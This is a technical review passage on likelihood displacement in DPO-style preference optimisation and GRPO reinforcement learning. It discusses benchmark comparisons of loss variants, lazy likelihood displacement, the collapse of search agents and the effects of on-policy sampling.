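| Extracting three facts from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The model's score on the sorting task fell by 30 points. It sometimes chose the wrong label and sometimes invented one, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invented labels peaked at 19.6% of answers when the margin was about 3 and fell to 10.6% by the end, while wrong choices among the valid labels kept increasing. The preference data contained no examples of sorting or fact extraction, yet the model kept its ability to extract facts.

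Yuan didn't train a model without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show whether the term reduced or increased the damage. Suppressing rejected responses may have caused it, but so may the SFT term itself, which trained the model mostly on long analytical answers when the sorting task requires a bare label. The result does show that a steady log-probability for preferred responses is not a sufficient safety check, because correct answers to other prompts became less likely while the preferred responses in the training data did not.

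### Do the remedies beat DPO under equal conditions?

Most papers test their own loss with their own models and settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, using the same code and the same pairs of the model's own GSM8K solutions. Each loss had five runs. The variants most relevant to displacement scored as follows:

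| Loss | Treatment of the preferred response | GSM8K accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | SFT loss included | 53.9% (0.6) |
| DPO-Positive | Penalty for a fall | 53.6% (1.8) |
| IPO | None, only a limit on the margin | 52.4% (0.8) |
| Cal-DPO | Implicit reward tied to a target | 52.2% (1.6) |
| CPO | SFT loss included | 51.4% (1.6) |
| KTO | Separate score | 50.5% (2.1) |
| DPO | None | 49.8% (2.3) |
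| APO | Separate score | 48.1% (2.7) |

No variant was significantly better than DPO after correcting for 19 comparisons, but this result doesn't justify Li's conclusion that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. ORPO's advantage of 4.1 points was not significant, so the experiment was too small to rule out gains of that size. All four losses that anchor the preferred response did better than DPO, by about three points on average. We would expect this if preventing the fall helps in mathematics, though all four comparisons use the same five DPO runs.

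IPO's result weakens this reading, because it gained almost as much without protecting the preferred response. SFT alone reached 54.4% in a related set of runs, more than any preference loss in the table, so ORPO and CPO may have benefited from imitation itself. Testing the displacement explanation would require knowing how far the probability of the preferred responses fell in each run, which the accuracies don't measure.

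Two problems with the set-up add to the uncertainty. Li used each method's published default settings, which makes the comparison informative for a practitioner who won't tune anything but unfair to a loss like PRO, whose extra parameter matters so much. A software error also kept the training data in the same order across runs that were meant to differ. After fixing it, Li retrained some of the methods three times each, but not DPO-Positive or the other anchored losses. IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, so the choice of loss probably matters on this task.

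The advantage may not carry over to other tasks or larger models. On harder competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a reinforcement learning method all scored within 0.54 points of each other. At 7 billion parameters, the order on GSM8K reversed: DPO reached 83.9%, ahead of IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and SFT (76.4%). SimPO, which uses no reference model, had been by far the worst at the smaller size but was the best at this one, with 85.8%. Outside mathematics, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on writing product reviews in the style of particular users. None of the four alternatives was consistently better than DPO, and in several cases their reviews matched the users' real ones noticeably less well.

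## Does reinforcement learning with negative examples have the same problem?

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad answers. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics and used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, often eight, and an automatic checker scores each one, for example 1 for a correct final result and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. The process then repeats with new answers from the updated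 model.

### The same two gradients

If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With two correct answers out of eight, these are 1.73 and −0.58. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show that GRPO with such scores is a form of preference optimisation between the correct and the wrong group. Up to a constant factor, the first step on a group moves the parameters by

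$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\, \sum_i g_i^+ \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\, \sum_j g_j^-$$

where $g_i^+$ and $g_j^-$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers. With one answer of each kind, both weights are 1 and the step is $g^+ - g^-$, the direction of a DPO step.

In larger groups, the upward weights still add up to the same total as the downward ones. The log-probability of a correct answer therefore changes in proportion to a difference between two averages:

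$$\Delta \ln \pi(y_i^+ \mid x) \;\propto\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i'}\, \langle g_i^+, g_{i'}^+ \rangle \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{j}\, \langle g_i^+, g_j^- \rangle$$

A correct answer loses probability if its gradient is, on average, more aligned with the gradients of the wrong answers than with those of the correct ones, including its own. Suppose there are four of each and all gradients have length 1. The gradients of any two correct answers have an inner product of 0.5, those of any two wrong ones 0.8 (perhaps because they make the same mistake), and those of a correct and a wrong one 0.7. A correct answer's average inner product with the correct answers is then $(1 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.625$, and its average with the wrong ones is 0.7. The difference is $0.625 - 0.7 = -0.075$, so every correct answer loses probability. By contrast, in a DPO pair with gradients of equal length, the preferred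 response can't lose probability.

GRPO limits the damage in ways that ordinary DPO doesn't. It trains on new samples from the current model, so a wrong answer that has become rare seldom appears again, whereas DPO pushes the same rejected response down in every pass over the data. GRPO also clips its updates, so it stops pushing down a token of a wrong answer once the token's probability has fallen by a set fraction, commonly 20%, since the model generated the answer. But clipping doesn't stop a correct answer's probability from falling as a side effect of pushing down wrong ones, and the limit resets with each new batch.

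### Correct answers that gain little

Deng, Ren and colleagues call the effect lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ if training improves the objective but

$$\ln \pi_{\mathrm{final}}(y^+ \mid x) < \ln \pi_{\mathrm{initial}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

for a small constant $\epsilon \ge 0$. With $\epsilon = 0$, this is likelihood displacement for a single response. With a positive $\epsilon$, it also covers answers that become slightly more likely, so a report of lazy displacement doesn't mean that correct answers lost probability.

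To measure the effect, Deng, Ren and colleagues had three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, each write eight answers to every question in a maths set, and kept the questions that received both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. They repeated this with the negative advantages set to zero, which leaves only the part of the update that pushes up the probability of correct answers.

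In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct answers lost probability on a significant share of the questions. In the two Qwen models, the probability of many correct answers barely changed. Without the downward push, correct answers gained much more probability, often several times as much on the questions where GRPO had raised it least. On some questions, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct answers gained more with the push.

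Dropping the wrong answers altogether isn't a good remedy. After full training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 on five maths tests with ordinary GRPO and 39.8 when trained on only the correct answers.

The wrong answers to the questions with the smallest gains were often nearly right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left out 29 when comparing them with the odd numbers, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO gave the correct steps the same penalty as the mistake. In another case, the DeepSeek model got the right result several times but kept checking it until it reached the length limit, which counted as a failure.

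### Sparing the correct steps

The proposed correction reduces the penalty on such steps. For each token in a wrong answer, it computes how much lowering that token's probability would lower the probability of the group's correct answers. The formula multiplies the similarity of the hidden embeddings by the similarity of the prediction errors, so it keeps the coefficients that the CHES score replaces with 1. If the result exceeds a threshold, GRPO multiplies the token's penalty by $2\,|0.5 - p|$, where $p$ is the fraction of the group's answers that are correct. The selected tokens get no penalty when four of eight answers are correct, and three quarters of the usual penalty when one of eight is correct.

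In the single-update test, removing the penalty from the selected tokens increased the gains of correct answers on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little. The method added about 4% to the time per training step for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Two of the five tests are small: AIME24 has 30 problems and the AMC set has 40, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The last two columns leave them out:

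| Model | GRPO, all five tests | With correction | GRPO, three larger tests | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 37.8 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.9 | 51.7 |

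The correction raised the five-test average in all six cases, but it raised the average on the larger tests in only three. The biggest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, came from solving five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem. The experiment shows that the method protects correct answers from the downward push, but not that this reliably makes models better at mathematics.

### The collapse of search agents

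Displacement may do more harm when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer factual questions using a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the returned passages, searches again if necessary and then answers. The reward depends only on the final answer. Other researchers had already found that GRPO training of such agents tends to break down. In this study, the reward of all four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, dropped to zero within 300 training steps.

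In the run that Deng, Li and colleagues describe in detail, the collapse had three phases. At first, the reward rose but the likelihood of correct answers stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood fell slowly while the reward kept rising, so someone watching only the reward would have missed the problem. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and the reward fell.

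The study names two factors that make the downward push on wrong answers more harmful to correct ones.

An agent can search for the right thing and still give the wrong answer. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a search in a correct answer. GRPO penalised these good searches along with the errors that followed. The likelihood of the first query fell faster than that of the next action, and the queries eventually turned into nonsense.

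The softmax gives unlikely tokens larger gradients, and from about step 80, wrong answers were consistently less likely than correct ones. Passages from a search engine are unlike text the model would write, and the model's own next words become less likely with each round of search.

Deng, Li and colleagues argue that the two factors create a "death spiral". As correct answers lose probability, the model becomes less certain and writes less likely answers. When these answers are wrong, they have larger gradients, which lower the probability of correct answers further. In single-update tests on the 3-billion-parameter chat model, correct answers lost probability on more than half of the questions during steps 120 to 140.

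The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability over tokens, rose steeply before the collapse. The lost probability didn't go to the model's most likely tokens, where the squeezing effect predicts it would go. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, predictions became more concentrated instead. Displacement can therefore occur whether predictions spread out or concentrate, and a check for overconfident predictions would have missed this failure.

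The remedy adds a penalty to the GRPO loss when a correct answer becomes less likely than it was when the model generated it. The penalty also covers answers whose advantage is zero. It applies to a query or final answer only if its total log-probability has fallen, and then only to the tokens whose log-probability fell. It resembles the penalty in DPO-Positive, but compares against a recent version of the model instead of a fixed reference. For the 3-billion-parameter chat model, training without the penalty collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it.

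The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets. It includes PPO, which is usually steadier than GRPO in this setting:

| Model | PPO | GRPO, best result before collapse | GRPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 32.5 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 38.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |

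A version that encourages further searches by weakening the penalty on the final answer raised the 3-billion-parameter base model to 44.0%. Part of each gain probably comes from longer training, since the ordinary GRPO runs ended in collapse.

It is harder to establish whether displacement causes the collapse. Other researchers blame extreme weights on unlikely wrong answers, or differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Deng, Li and colleagues object that neither theory explains why PPO is steadier or why the reward declines before the final collapse. Preventing the fall in likelihood also prevented the collapse, which supports their account. But a penalty on falling likelihoods also keeps the model close to its previous version, which could help against the other proposed causes too. One useful test would be to measure the likelihood of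 correct answers under PPO. If it also fell there, but without a collapse, displacement couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Does on-policy data prevent displacement?

Ren expects on-policy data to help because squeezing is weaker when the rejected answer is likely under the model. Ren also cites experiments in which on-policy versions of DPO often did better than off-policy ones. But someone or something has to judge the new answers, which brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to avoid.

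But on-policy data don't always prevent displacement. In the refusal experiment, the pairs came from the models' own answers, and the preferred refusals still lost probability. Tajwar and colleagues drew both responses from the reference model in a small artificial task, and the preferred responses became more likely with few prompts but less likely with many. Their Pythia model also trained on pairs it had written itself, and both responses lost probability.

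These models generated their answers before training began, so the data became slightly more outdated with each update. But outdated data can't explain the single-update results for GRPO, because each answer came from the same model that the update changed, and some correct answers still lost probability.

The gradient condition, which compares the cosine between the two gradients with the ratio of their lengths, may explain why on-policy data help only partly. If the model wrote both responses, it usually gives the rejected one a higher probability than it would give an off-policy one, so the gradient lengths are closer and the preferred response is less likely to fall. But two answers from one model also tend to be more alike, which raises the cosine. For example, if an off-policy pair has gradient lengths of 1 for the preferred response and 3 for the rejected one, with a cosine of 0.2,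 the preferred response becomes more likely, because $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$. If an on-policy pair has lengths of 1 and 1.2 and a cosine of 0.9, the preferred response becomes less likely even though squeezing is weaker, because $1 - 1.08 = -0.08$.

On-policy samples can also be unlikely. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of the model's own samples, so when entropy rises, as it did in the search agents, the samples become less likely on average. This weakens the protection that Ren describes when it is most needed.

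The greater benefit of fresh samples may be that they show where the probability has gone. If a model in refusal training starts to comply, its next batch will contain compliant answers, which a judge can mark as bad. A fixed dataset never includes them. This could explain why Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy DPO learned faster and reached better results than offline DPO in synthetic tasks whose best responses were rare under the reference model. But GRPO can correct itself only while some answers succeed, because when every answer in a group fails, all advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal.

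### When the model keeps training on its own answers

Repeated on-policy training can also concentrate too much probability on good answers. Tomihari (2026) argues in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that rewarding a model's own samples reinforces what it already tends to write. Because hidden embeddings of different texts are similar, raising a token's probability in one context also raises it in others. In Tomihari's experiments, GRPO lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, the opposite of what happened in the search agents. The argument covers rewarded answers but not the effect of pushing down the probability of wrong ones.

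*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind NCA) studies repeated preference training mathematically, focusing on IPO and finding similar behaviour for DPO. In each round, a share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The reference model is a mixture of the current model, with weight $\alpha$, and a fixed model, with weight $1-\alpha$. If raters rank the responses consistently, more on-policy sampling and a more frequently updated reference both push probability towards the top-ranked response. With $\alpha = 1$, that response eventually gets all the probability.

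If preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, training may never settle. Let raters prefer the winner of each pair with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + a$. In the notation used here, where a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes, the probabilities of the three responses keep oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

For 80% majorities ($a = 0.3$), $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the left side is 3.25 when all responses are on-policy. When 40% are on-policy, it is 0.73, and training that starts near an even split converges to it. The same patterns appeared in simulations with 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistent sets of preferences, each built from human ratings of four responses.

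This model can't show displacement through shared parameters, because it gives every response its own score and assumes each round reaches its exact optimum. It does show that more on-policy data isn't always better. The suggested safeguards are smaller updates, a more stable reference model and some responses from a fixed source. In a real language model, the fixed source would bring back off-policy responses, which are the most prone to squeezing.
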